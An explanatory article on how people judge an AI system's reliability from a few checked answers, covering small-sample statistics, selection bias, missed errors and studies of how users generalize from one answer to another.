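# How people decide whether to trust an AI system after checking a few of its answers

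## What a few checks can and cannot show

People who use AI systems such as chatbots rarely have a measured error rate for their task. Most form an opinion from a few answers they happened to check, then rely on it for work they never check. Researchers in psychology, economics and human-computer interaction study how people form these opinions and how accurate they are. Statistics provides a standard for judging that accuracy, because anyone can use it to calculate how much confidence a few checked answers justify.

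A user might test a new chatbot by asking it about the plot of a novel she has just finished, a train connection, a conversion from ounces to grams, the opening hours of her library and a clause in her lease. She knows or looks up the answers, and the chatbot gets all five right. A week later she asks it to draft a letter disputing a tax bill and sends the letter without looking anything up.

Each of her five comparisons is a spot check, in which a user compares an AI answer with something she knows or can look up. Her trust is her expectation that the system will do a task correctly. Researchers measure it with rating scales or by asking users to estimate the chance of success. Reliance is what she does, in this case sending the letter. Calibration is how closely the accuracy she expects matches the system's actual accuracy. If she expects the system to be right 95% of the time and it is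 right 80% of the time, her trust is 15 percentage points too high.

Trust and reliance need separate names because one can change without the other. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people a chatbot that helped with everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. The chatbot first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Those people accepted 60% of its responses unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group, but the two groups rated their general trust similarly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, also recorded both how accurate people believed an AI system to be and whether they accepted its output or acted on their own.

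### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose the five questions were a random sample of everything the user will ask, and that she judged every answer correctly. If the system errs at a rate *e*, the chance that *n* checks find no error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. A system that errs on 1% of answers therefore passes all five checks 95% of the time (0.99⁵), one that errs on 10% passes 59% of the time, and one that errs on 20% passes 33% of the time. Five correct answers thus do little to distinguish an excellent system from a mediocre one.

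The same formula also gives the error rates that remain plausible when every checked answer is correct. By convention, statisticians set the upper limit at the error rate that would produce this result only 5% of the time. For five checks, solving (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of 45%. By this standard, the user with the tax letter has ruled out only error rates above 45%.

| Random checks, no errors found | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Chance that a system erring 10% of the time does this well | Expected accuracy, starting from a uniform prior |
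|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| 5 | 45% | 59% | 86% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% | 92% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | under 0.01% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | practically zero | 99.7% |

For longer runs, the limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, for series of more than 30 patients. With five checks, the rule gives 60%, well above the exact 45%. Bounding the error rate at 1% takes about 300 checks with no errors. A user who asked ten questions a day and verified every answer would need a month to do that many.

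Professional testers have the same problem. Many specialised tests of AI models have only tens of questions because experts must write and grade them, and testers often compute error bars using a bell-curve approximation that works for large samples. It puts the standard error at √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of right answers and *n* is the number of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that when a model gets everything right, *p* is 1 and the error bar has zero width. Even 100 questions were too few in their simulations, where nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

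One remedy that Bowyer and colleagues recommend is a Bayesian calculation, which also estimates what matters most to a user, the chance that the next answer will be right. It starts from a prior, which describes how likely each possible accuracy seems before any check. A uniform prior treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *s* right answers and *f* wrong ones, the updated opinion follows a beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *f* + 1. Its mean, (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2), is the estimated chance that the next answer will be right. Five right answers give 6/7, or 86%, while four right and one wrong give 5/7, or 71%. A single error in five checks should therefore lower the estimate by about 14 points for a user who began with no opinion. Even after five right answers, the system's accuracy remains uncertain, as the central 95% of the distribution runs from 54%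 to above 99%.

Few people begin with no opinion of an AI system, and when they check only a few answers, their prior opinion strongly affects what they conclude. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss a dye used in radiology that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye that has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new dye's risk, twelve times the old dye's rate. With a prior centred on the old dye's record, the 95% upper limit falls to 0.11%. They also warn against using an upper limit as an estimate. Someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot after five clean checks should therefore expect an error rate of 14% under the uniform prior, and treat the 45% upper limit as a measure of how little she has ruled out.

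A prior belief works like a set of imagined earlier observations. Suppose a user has good reason to think a system is right 90% of the time, and her belief counts for as much as 20 observations, 18 right and 2 wrong. Five correct answers raise her estimate to 92%, while four correct answers and one error lower it to 88%. The error makes a difference of 4 points for her and 14 for the newcomer, and both are reasoning correctly. To judge whether someone reacted too strongly or too weakly to an error (Biswas and colleagues found reactions too weak on average), an observer has to know how reliable that person thought the system was beforehand and how firmly they believed it.

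### Checks that users choose

All of this assumes a random sample, but real users pick their own test questions and tend to pick ones they can grade. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that computer engineering students most often caught AI errors in coding and technical topics, the areas they knew. Suppose half of a user's questions fall in her own field, where the system is right 95% of the time, and half fall outside it, where the system is right 75% of the time. If she checks only questions in her field, she will estimate about 95% accuracy, while the true figure across all her questions is 85%. More checks in her field would make her more confident in her estimate without correcting it. Users can also underestimate accuracy, for instance when a specialist tests a chatbot on the hardest parts of her subject and then uses it for routine letters.

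Checks on similar questions also give less information than the same number of checks on unrelated ones. A system may be accurate on one topic and inaccurate on another, so its answers within a topic tend to be right or wrong together. Bowyer and colleagues show that error bars that ignore this clustering are too narrow. In the extreme case, where the system gets everything on a topic right or everything wrong, five checks on one topic give no more information than one check, and the upper limit on the error rate after one correct answer is 95%.

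Checking answers because they look suspicious distorts the sample in a different way. In a US survey that Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues ran in May 2025 (*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 2026), 11% of those who described their checking habits said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This is a sensible use of limited time and will catch some errors, but it fails as a way to estimate an error rate. Kelley and colleagues worry about the errors that look fine and so never prompt a check.

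Checking only the answers that look odd can give a very inaccurate error rate. In an invented example, a system gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Five of the wrong answers look odd, and so do five of the right ones. A user checks those ten and correctly identifies the five errors. She would estimate an error rate of 50% if she went by only the answers she checked, or 5% if she assumed every unchecked answer was correct, while the true rate is 20%.

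### Errors that the checker misses

A user can also look straight at a wrong answer and pass it. If 20% of answers are wrong and she notices half of the errors, the system appears to err 10% of the time. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the general relation for AI models that grade other models' answers, and the algebra is the same for a human checker. Write θ for the true accuracy, *q*₁ for the chance that the checker accepts a right answer and *q*₀ for the chance that she catches a wrong one. Then

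apparent accuracy = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ).

With θ = 0.8, *q*₁ = 1 and *q*₀ = 0.5, this gives 0.9, as in the example. False alarms have the opposite effect and make a system look less accurate. A checker who catches 70% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of right ones will overrate any system whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrate any system above that.

A clean record is also weaker evidence when the user misses errors. For a user who notices half of all errors, the upper limit on the error rate after five clean checks rises from 45% to 90%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 600 clean checks. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a severe case in which an automated checker for AI agents that handle customer transactions caught roughly a fifth of the known kinds of error. If such a checker flags 10% of cases, the true error rate may be near 50%, according to the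 paper's order-of-magnitude estimate. If it flags none, the true rate has no upper limit until people independently grade some of the cases.

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, two of every three responses broke one requirement, such as a deadline for installing the lock, and participants could see the list of requirements beside each response. When the researchers later explained each fault, participants said they had noticed it in 50% of cases if the chatbot had asked no questions first and in 40% if it had, a gap that chance could explain. They had named the fault in writing at the time in fewer cases (38% and 30%). In a pilot with 21 people, six caught a broken requirement, but only one caught a factual error, a statement that contradicted its source. The assumption that people notice half of the errors is therefore fairly generous for a user with no checklist beside the answer.

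In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers that GPT-5 had given to reasoning problems in August 2025. The researchers had planted a wrong conclusion in seven of them. Participants accepted between 71% and 81% of the correct answers, depending on the length of the explanation. They recognised 54% of the wrong answers when the explanation was of medium length, 31% when it was long and 25% when it was short. With short explanations, they therefore accepted about 75% of wrong answers and 71% of right ones, so their verdicts did not help to tell the two apart. Even at medium length, by the formula above, a system that is right 80% of the time would seem right 74% of the time, and one that is right 50% of the time would seem right 63% of the time, which reduces a 30-point gap to 11 points. The sample was small and the seven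 wrong answers were spread over three lengths, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the low detection rate fits what Zheng and colleagues found.

Users may have no way of knowing that a model has given them false answers. In the survey behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Another 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. One unsure participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected", which is better supported than a flat no because people can miss hallucinations.

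### What people make of small samples

Psychologists described the tendency to read too much into a few cases long before chatbots existed. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) argued that people expect even a tiny sample to resemble the population it comes from. The law of large numbers guarantees this resemblance for very large samples, and they ironically called the belief that it also holds for small ones the "law of small numbers". They asked statistically trained psychologists at professional meetings to suppose that an experiment on 20 subjects had given a statistically significant result, and to estimate the chance that a further group of 10 would give one by itself. The median answer was 85%. A reasonable estimate is 48%, and only 9 of 84 respondents came close to it.

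One of their examples has almost the same numbers as the chatbot user's test. A researcher watches five infants choose between two toys, and four prefer the same one. Many psychologists would feel some confidence that the preference is real, yet if infants had no preference, a result at least that lopsided would still occur three times in eight. A program that answered yes-or-no questions at random would get at least four out of five right 19% of the time.

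Tversky and Kahneman also noticed that believers in the law of small numbers seldom attribute a surprising result to chance, because they find a cause for it. A chatbot user who gets four good answers and one wrong train time may conclude that the system is bad at timetables. She may be right, but a system that gets 10% of questions wrong on every subject will also make exactly one mistake in five answers about a third of the time.

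Later experiments that paid people for accuracy had similar results. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) found that participants overestimated how often short runs of coin flips come out balanced between heads and tails, and underestimated how closely large samples follow the true odds. If both habits carry over to judging AI, people will read too much into their own five checks and give too little weight to a published test with thousands of questions.

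Rare failures raise a further problem, which researchers study as "decisions from experience", where people learn the odds by trying the options instead of being told. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between gambles for small sums of real money. Half read the odds, while the other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its payoffs before choosing. This second group stopped early, after a median of 15 presses for both buttons together.

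One pair of gambles resembles the choice between a safe method and a tool that occasionally fails badly. The safe option always lost 3 points. The risky option lost 32 points 10% of the time and nothing otherwise, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% took the risky option, compared with 72% of those who had sampled outcomes. All 12 samplers who saw the big loss less often than its probability implied took the risky option, as did 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Across all the gambles, 78% of samplers saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Recent draws also counted for more. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

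Hertwig and colleagues concluded that people who learn from experience choose as if they gave rare events too little weight. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the data and attributed nearly all of the effect to unrepresentative samples. In their own replication, 46 students reported odds that matched the frequencies they had seen almost perfectly (median correlation 0.97), so they had read their unrepresentative samples correctly. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that some underweighting remains beyond sampling error, though researchers still debate how much. The dispute matters less for someone checking a chatbot than for theories of choice, because a user who stops after five checks has an unrepresentative sample either way.

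Sampling error alone can lead users of the same system to different conclusions about its reliability. Suppose 100 people each check five random answers from a system that errs 10% of the time, and they judge every answer correctly. About 59 of them will see no errors, 33 will see one, and 8 will see two or more. Going by what they saw, these groups will estimate the error rate at 0%, 20%, and 40% or higher, respectively. None will arrive at the true rate of 10%, because five checks can only produce multiples of 20%.

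## Seeing one answer and predicting another: 19,000 human judgements

The arithmetic so far assumes every question is drawn from one pool with one error rate. But the question a real user checks is seldom the one she needs answered next. After a chatbot gets her train connection right, she still has to decide whether that is evidence of how well it will answer a question about a tax letter.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make this decision. They use the term "human generalization function" for the rule people follow. The function takes a question, a model's answer to it and a second question, and gives the person's estimate of the chance that the model will get the second question right. For example, someone who has seen a model answer college physics questions may expect it to manage elementary mathematics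 but conclude nothing about Japanese literature.

### How the survey worked

Vafa and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Respondents first estimated how likely a large language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had done on a different question and could revise their estimate. Each respondent was paid $2.50 for 15 such pairs of questions, which typically took 12 minutes. The survey did not name any model, so a product's reputation could not sway the estimates.

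The questions came from two collections that researchers use to test AI models. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. BIG-Bench Hard has tasks meant to be difficult for language models, such as working out who plays where in a football team after a series of swaps. The survey used 22 of these tasks. Together, the two collections supplied 79 tasks and 16,347 questions.

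In a pilot survey with randomly paired questions, most people's estimates did not change at all. The 16,347 questions can form about 267 million ordered pairs, and sampling them at random would mostly have recorded no change. Vafa and colleagues therefore used a "bandit" method, in which early results guide the choice of later pairs. After each of seven stages, they trained a small language model to predict which pairs change people's minds. They drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions, and the rest from elsewhere in case the model had missed some.

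The seven stages produced 18,480 judgements. The researchers asked at least eight people about each of the 492 pairs in a final test set and kept the majority response for each pair, which brings the total to 18,972. Because of the search, the dataset contains far more changes of mind than random questions would produce, so it cannot show how often people change their minds in ordinary use.

Leaving an estimate unchanged after seeing one answer is often reasonable. If a user believes a system is 90% accurate, and holds that belief as firmly as if it were based on 20 observations, one more right answer should raise her estimate by only half a point, even if she thinks the two questions draw on the same ability. Most people would report that as no change. The survey recorded respondents' first estimates but not how firmly they held them, so its data can't show whether people who didn't change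 their estimates were being reasonable or failing to learn.

### Which answers change people's minds

People revised their predictions more often after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one. Vafa and colleagues applied their best prediction model to 10,000 random pairs, and it put the average chance of a revision at 0.46 when the first answer was wrong and 0.32 when it was right. Both figures may be too high for random pairs, because revisions were unusually common in the model's training data. But the survey responses showed the same difference.

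Anyone who expects a system to be right should react more to a wrong answer than to a right one, because the wrong answer is more surprising, so this difference need not be a prejudice against machines. Only a person who thinks right and wrong answers are equally likely should react equally to both. For the user with the 90% belief, one right answer raises that belief by half a percentage point, and one wrong answer lowers it by more than four.

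The subject of the two questions also mattered. According to the prediction model, an error in chemistry is likely to change people's estimates for a question about metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom doesn't change their estimates for arithmetic. Difficulty seemed to matter too. A wrong answer to a basic question about colour had a larger predicted effect on expectations for a hard chemistry question than a right answer, which had little effect. One respondent wrote, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". This is human projection, the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for AI. Vafa and colleagues warn that such readings of individual examples do not always hold.

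People's revisions were regular enough for software to predict them. The best predictor was BERT, a 2018 language model that is small by later standards, which reached an AUC of 0.81 after further training on the survey data. AUC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a pair of questions that changed people's estimates than to a pair that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A predictor given only whether the first answer was right reached 0.60, and one also given whether both questions came from the same task reached 0.69. The wording of the questions therefore helps considerably in predicting how people will generalize.

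The 0.81 is probably too high, though, because the test left out the ambiguous pairs in the middle. Two thirds of the test pairs came from the 1% that the bandit's predictions ranked as most likely to change minds, and the rest came from the bottom 1%. Even so, only 43% of the test pairs changed the majority's estimate, so at least a third of the top-ranked pairs did not change it.

People may have learned this rule from judging one another. In a smaller experiment on high-school chemistry and logic puzzles, Vafa and colleagues told respondents that the answers came from either people or AI systems, without revealing which. Respondents' estimates were better calibrated when the answers came from people. The human answerers were right more often than the models when respondents were more than 70% confident of a right answer, and wrong more often when respondents were less than 30% confident.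 The human answers came from only 15 people and covered two subjects, so the result is suggestive and may not generalize.

### Accuracy on the questions people choose

An ordinary benchmark fixes the questions in advance. Let *t*(*x*) be 1 if a model answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it does not, and let *p*(*x*) be the share of the test that question *x* makes up. Then

benchmark accuracy = Σ *p*(*x*) *t*(*x*).

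In use, people decide what to ask, and their choices depend on what they believe the model can do. Vafa and colleagues write *h*(*x* | *f*) for the share of questions of type *x* that people give to model *f*, so that

deployed performance = Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) *t*(*x*).

A better model raises *t*, but it also changes *h*, and the second effect can outweigh the first. In the researchers' example, one model can do all arithmetic and nothing else. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question. A user who correctly sees that the first model is good only for arithmetic will use it only for that. But if she concludes that the second model is good at all mathematics, she will also give it single-variable calculus questions, which it will get wrong.

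Suppose she has ten questions of each kind. She asks the first model ten questions and gets ten right answers. She asks the second model all thirty and gets twenty right answers and ten wrong ones. Deployed performance falls from 100% to 67%, but she has ten more right answers. If a right answer is worth 1 to her and a wrong one does α of harm, the first model is worth 10 and the second is worth 20 − 10α. The better model therefore leaves her worse off only if α is greater than 1, meaning a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

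How confident she should be before relying on an answer also depends on α, the harm of an error relative to the benefit of a right answer. If she thinks the answer is right with probability *b*, relying on it is worth *b* − α(1 − *b*) on average, which is positive when *b* is above α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, and 99% when it does 99 times as much.

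Vafa and colleagues also prove that the reversal is possible for any two models where one is at least as good on every question, provided the better model fails some question and the weaker one can answer some question. The proof relies on perverse users, who ask the better model only a question it fails and the weaker one only a question it can answer, so it doesn't show that a reversal is likely.

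The economist Gans (2026) reaches a related result in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, which analyses systems that are reliable on one task and unreliable on a similar one. He compares such a system to a bridge, with pylons where its knowledge is solid and weaker planks between them. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8, the average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres. A user who will accept no more than 6 metres should therefore refuse to cross, even though the plain average looks safe. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. A user who could see the pylons would use the short spans and avoid the others. The plain average misleads in this way when a test weights every span equally. A benchmark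 that sampled tasks in proportion to their use would give the 6.8-metre figure.

In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), the damage comes from the worker's effort rather than the choice of questions. In the model, a worker with limited time can either put more care into each AI-assisted project or complete more projects. If she judges the AI correctly, a larger system improves their joint results. If she overrates it, she puts too little care into each project, and over some range a larger system makes the joint results worse. If she underrates it, larger systems still help, but more slowly. This result is also theoretical, and how often it occurs depends on how far real workers misjudge their tools.

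### Did the strongest model do worst?

To look for a reversal in real models, Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them 500 random pairs of questions and compared their answers with what people would have expected. When a model got the second question right, the researchers added *b*, people's belief that it would, to the model's total. When it got the question wrong, they added people's doubt, 1 − *b*, multiplied by α. Dividing the total by the highest possible total puts every score between 0 and 1.

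| Confidence threshold | Highest score | Lowest score | GPT-4's score | GPT-4's place among the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 (GPT-4) | 0.466 (Alpaca) | 0.569 | first |
| 90% | 0.408 (GPT-4) | 0.393 (three models) | 0.408 | first |
| 95% | 0.393 (Alpaca) | 0.384 (Llama-2 (70B)) | 0.386 | joint fifth |
| 99% | 0.392 (Alpaca) | 0.379 (GPT-4) | 0.379 | last |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, came first at the 50% threshold and last at 99%. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can induce false confidence. *Large language models don't behave like people*, an MIT news article from July 2024, generalized this to say that more capable models tend to do worse than smaller ones in high-stakes situations.

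The table only weakly supports that statement. The gap between the best and worst models is 0.103 at the 50% threshold and 0.013 at 99%. GPT-4 is still first at 90%, and at 95% it ties with two other models in the lower half. When the researchers repeated the analysis with cross-entropy, a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes more heavily, GPT-4 was still first at 95% and came last only at 99%.

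The scores have no error bars, and a gap of 0.013 could easily be noise. If a model got 150 of the 500 questions wrong, and people's beliefs about those questions had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error of the average belief would be 1.2 points, about as large as the gap between first and last place. All eight models answered the same questions, which removes some of this noise from the comparison but probably not all of it.

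The 99% column also measures something narrower than harm to users. With α at 99, almost all the weight falls on wrong answers, and the final division largely cancels out how many there were, so GPT-4's score benefits little from its fewer errors. The score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong, which is about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. A likely reason for GPT-4's low rank is that it got more of the first questions right, and each right answer raised people's expectations for the next question, even when GPT-4 then got it wrong. That would be a real drawback of good performance, but in these data it amounts to about one percentage point of misplaced belief.

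Those beliefs were simulated for the comparison. Respondents had judged hypothetical models, so the researchers used BERT to predict whether people would revise their estimates and used survey averages to set the size of each revision. This is a reasonable way to cover thousands of questions, but small errors in the simulation could reorder models whose scores differ by a hundredth.

The questions were also paired at random, whereas a user who wants help with contracts will probably test a chatbot on a contract and not on a sitcom. Most random pairs leave people's estimates unchanged, so the scores largely reflect how hard people thought a question would be for AI before they saw any answer. Respondents saw only one answer at a time, but users form an impression over many. Vafa and colleagues suggest that Bayes' rule could combine several single-answer revisions, under assumptions that they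 leave for others to test. Biswas and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by following the same people through three tasks in a row.

Some respondents saw a right answer to an economics question about saving and spending, and then thought a right answer to a sum with several brackets was more likely. Llama-2 (70B) answered the economics question correctly but got the sum wrong. It also tracked one set of position swaps in a football team but failed on another with almost the same wording. In these cases, people drew an inference that would have been sensible about a person but was wrong about the model. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate failure, so the examples do not show how often it happens.

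### Later models and later studies

All eight models date from early 2024 or before, and nobody appears to have repeated the survey with models from 2025 or 2026, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest. The findings about people may last longer, although Vafa and colleagues expect the human generalization function to change as people learn more about what the models can do.

Two of the same researchers worked on the nearest follow-up, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), which tested models instead of people. It argues that short exams work for humans because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule all of them out. For example, a person who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. If a model can fail in ways that no person would, the same questions are much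 weaker evidence that it understands the concept.

In one study, researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define and apply 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still misclassified about 28% of examples, where guessing would get 50% wrong, and they failed about 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with words that did not rhyme. The paper assumes that people who can define a concept can also apply it, which may not hold for people who have only memorised the definition. Even so, with error rates this high, a good explanation, which users can easily check, was weak evidence that these models could apply the concept.

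Explanations may also make users more confident in their predictions but not much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% over 700 questions, a gain that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82% depending on how the follow-up differed from the original question.

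Teaching people where a model fails has worked better. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 MMLU questions. They then taught them descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting its failures, although seeing the questions twice may account for some of the gain. In elementary mathematics, the share of correct predictions rose from 60% to 92%.

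For some other subjects, the lesson made predictions worse, with accuracy falling from 50% to 8% for machine learning and from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues found that participants seemed to have applied the descriptions to questions that did not clearly match them. The participants were mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and even they had trouble deciding which new questions resembled the failures they had just learned about.

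## Errors on easy questions: a mathematics test, a delegation game and a parenting chatbot

The respondent in Vafa and colleagues' survey who noticed that a model had trouble with an easy question was judging it as a teacher judges a pupil. A pupil who can't add fractions will probably fail at calculus too, so one easy mistake lowers expectations for everything harder. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) measured how far people apply this rule to AI systems, and what happens when a system's mistakes don't follow the human pattern. It reports three experiments. In the first, people predicted how ChatGPT would do on school mathematics problems. In the second, participants repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to an AI system or to a person. In the third, parents read conversations in which a parenting chatbot had misunderstood the question.

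### Why easy failures and hard successes count for more

Dreyfuss and Raux begin with what they call the ability model, a description of how people judge one another. Each candidate, whether a person or a system, has a single level of ability, and each task has a single level of difficulty. More able candidates do at least as well on every task, and no candidate does better on a harder task than on an easier one. The model also assumes that nearly everyone succeeds on easy questions, so a success there reveals little about ability, but a failure reveals more because the few failures come mostly from weak candidates. On hard questions, a success reveals more because it usually comes from a strong candidate. Examiners make similar assumptions when they use item response theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate pupils' proficiency from their answers.

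Suppose a user thinks a new system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system gets 98% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right, while a weak one gets 70% and 20% right. If she sees the system fail an easy question, which strong systems do 2% of the time and weak ones 30% of the time, the chance that it is strong falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.30), or 6%. If she instead sees it fail a hard question, the chance falls to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.80), or 27%.

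| What the user sees | Chance that the system is strong | Chance that it gets another hard question right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 45% |
| Failure on an easy question | 6% | 23% |
| Failure on a hard question | 27% | 34% |
| Success on an easy question | 58% | 49% |
| Success on a hard question | 78% | 59% |

The easy failure halves her expectation for a hard question, while the easy success raises it by only 4 points. (Dreyfuss and Raux print their formal condition on failures the other way round, which would make a hard failure the worse sign. This must be a slip, because it contradicts both the prediction they test and the standard item response models they cite.)

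The user's reasoning is correct as long as the questions that are easy for people are also easy for the system. But if a strong system gets 90% of questions right and a weak one 60%, however hard people find the questions, then any failure lowers the chance that the system is strong from 50% to 20%, and any success raises it from 50% to 60%. In that case, a user who gives extra weight to a failure on an easy question is making a mistake.

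Human projection can be partial. Dreyfuss and Raux write it as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI.

At λ = 0 a user sees the system's real strengths and weaknesses, and at λ = 1 she treats it exactly like a person. The formula follows from Bayesian reasoning if she starts with human difficulty as her best guess and then forms a vague impression of how hard the task is for the AI. Then λ = *s*²/(*s*² + *h*²), where *s* is the typical error in her impression and *h* is how much she thinks AI difficulty typically differs from human difficulty. If *s* is twice *h*, λ is 0.8. A user who knows less about AI should therefore rely more on what she knows about people.

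For this reason, Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. Projection also saves time, because a user who assumes the system has one general ability can learn something about every task from a few checks. Keeping a separate record for each kind of task avoids false inferences but requires far more checks. Which approach works better depends on how closely the tasks the system gets wrong match those people find hard.

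### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux tested for projection with a system whose errors did not match what people find difficult. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for fourth-grade, eighth-grade and high-school pupils. Many of the problems were not available online, which reduces the chance that a model had memorised the answers. An average of about 40 adults attempted each problem, and the researchers defined its difficulty as the percentage who got it wrong. Difficulty ranged from 0 to over 90, with an average of 30.

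They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the adults. People's success rate fell from about 95% on the easiest tenth of the problems to 21% on the hardest tenth, while ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level. In a linear fit, ChatGPT's success rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points for each point of difficulty, which could be due to chance.

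In December 2023, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular problems correctly, and another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Each participant first tried to solve the problem, which gave them a sense of its difficulty. The instructions did not mention difficulty, and neither group knew about the other. Participants earned a few cents for correct answers and for accurate estimates. *Human learning about AI performance* (Raux, 2023), the study's registered plan, described it as a test of "performance anthropomorphism", an earlier name for projection.

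Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, the average estimate of success fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT (a slope of −0.32) and 6.6 points for human test-takers (−0.66). Between a problem that everyone solves and one that 80% of people fail, expectations of ChatGPT therefore fell by about 26 points, while its actual success rate fell by roughly 8, if it fell at all. Participants overestimated ChatGPT on the easiest problems, giving it a 90% chance of success, and underestimated it on the hardest, giving it 65%. Its actual success rate was near 80% for both.

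Participants' estimates barely predicted which problems ChatGPT would get right. When a participant was ten points more confident about one problem than another, ChatGPT's success rate was only 0.6 points higher, compared with 5.8 points higher for human test-takers.

The slope may be flatter for ChatGPT because people only partly project human difficulty onto AI or, as Dreyfuss and Raux suggest, because they think machines are good at mathematics in general. The tenth of participants who were most optimistic about human test-takers had a slope of −0.35, close to the −0.32 for AI. This comparison is suggestive at best, because estimates can't exceed 100%, so a group that gives high estimates overall will tend to have a flatter slope whatever it believes about difficulty.

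The size of the participants' error also depended on the model. Dreyfuss and Raux ran the same problems through Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and its success rate fell by about 0.3 points for each point of difficulty. People who projected human difficulty onto Bard would have predicted that rate of decline almost exactly, but they would still have overrated Bard at every level of difficulty. GPT-4 got about 98% of the easiest problems right, and its success rate fell by only about 0.1 points per point of difficulty, so people with the same beliefs would have badly underrated it on hard problems.

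### One success or one failure

The same participants then did an experiment that closely resembles a spot check. They estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one of the hardest problems, saw its answer to a different problem and whether that answer was right, and then revised their estimate. The second problem was either very easy or very hard for people. The researchers dropped people who had misunderstood the instructions, which left 809 participants who judged ChatGPT and 231 who judged human test-takers.

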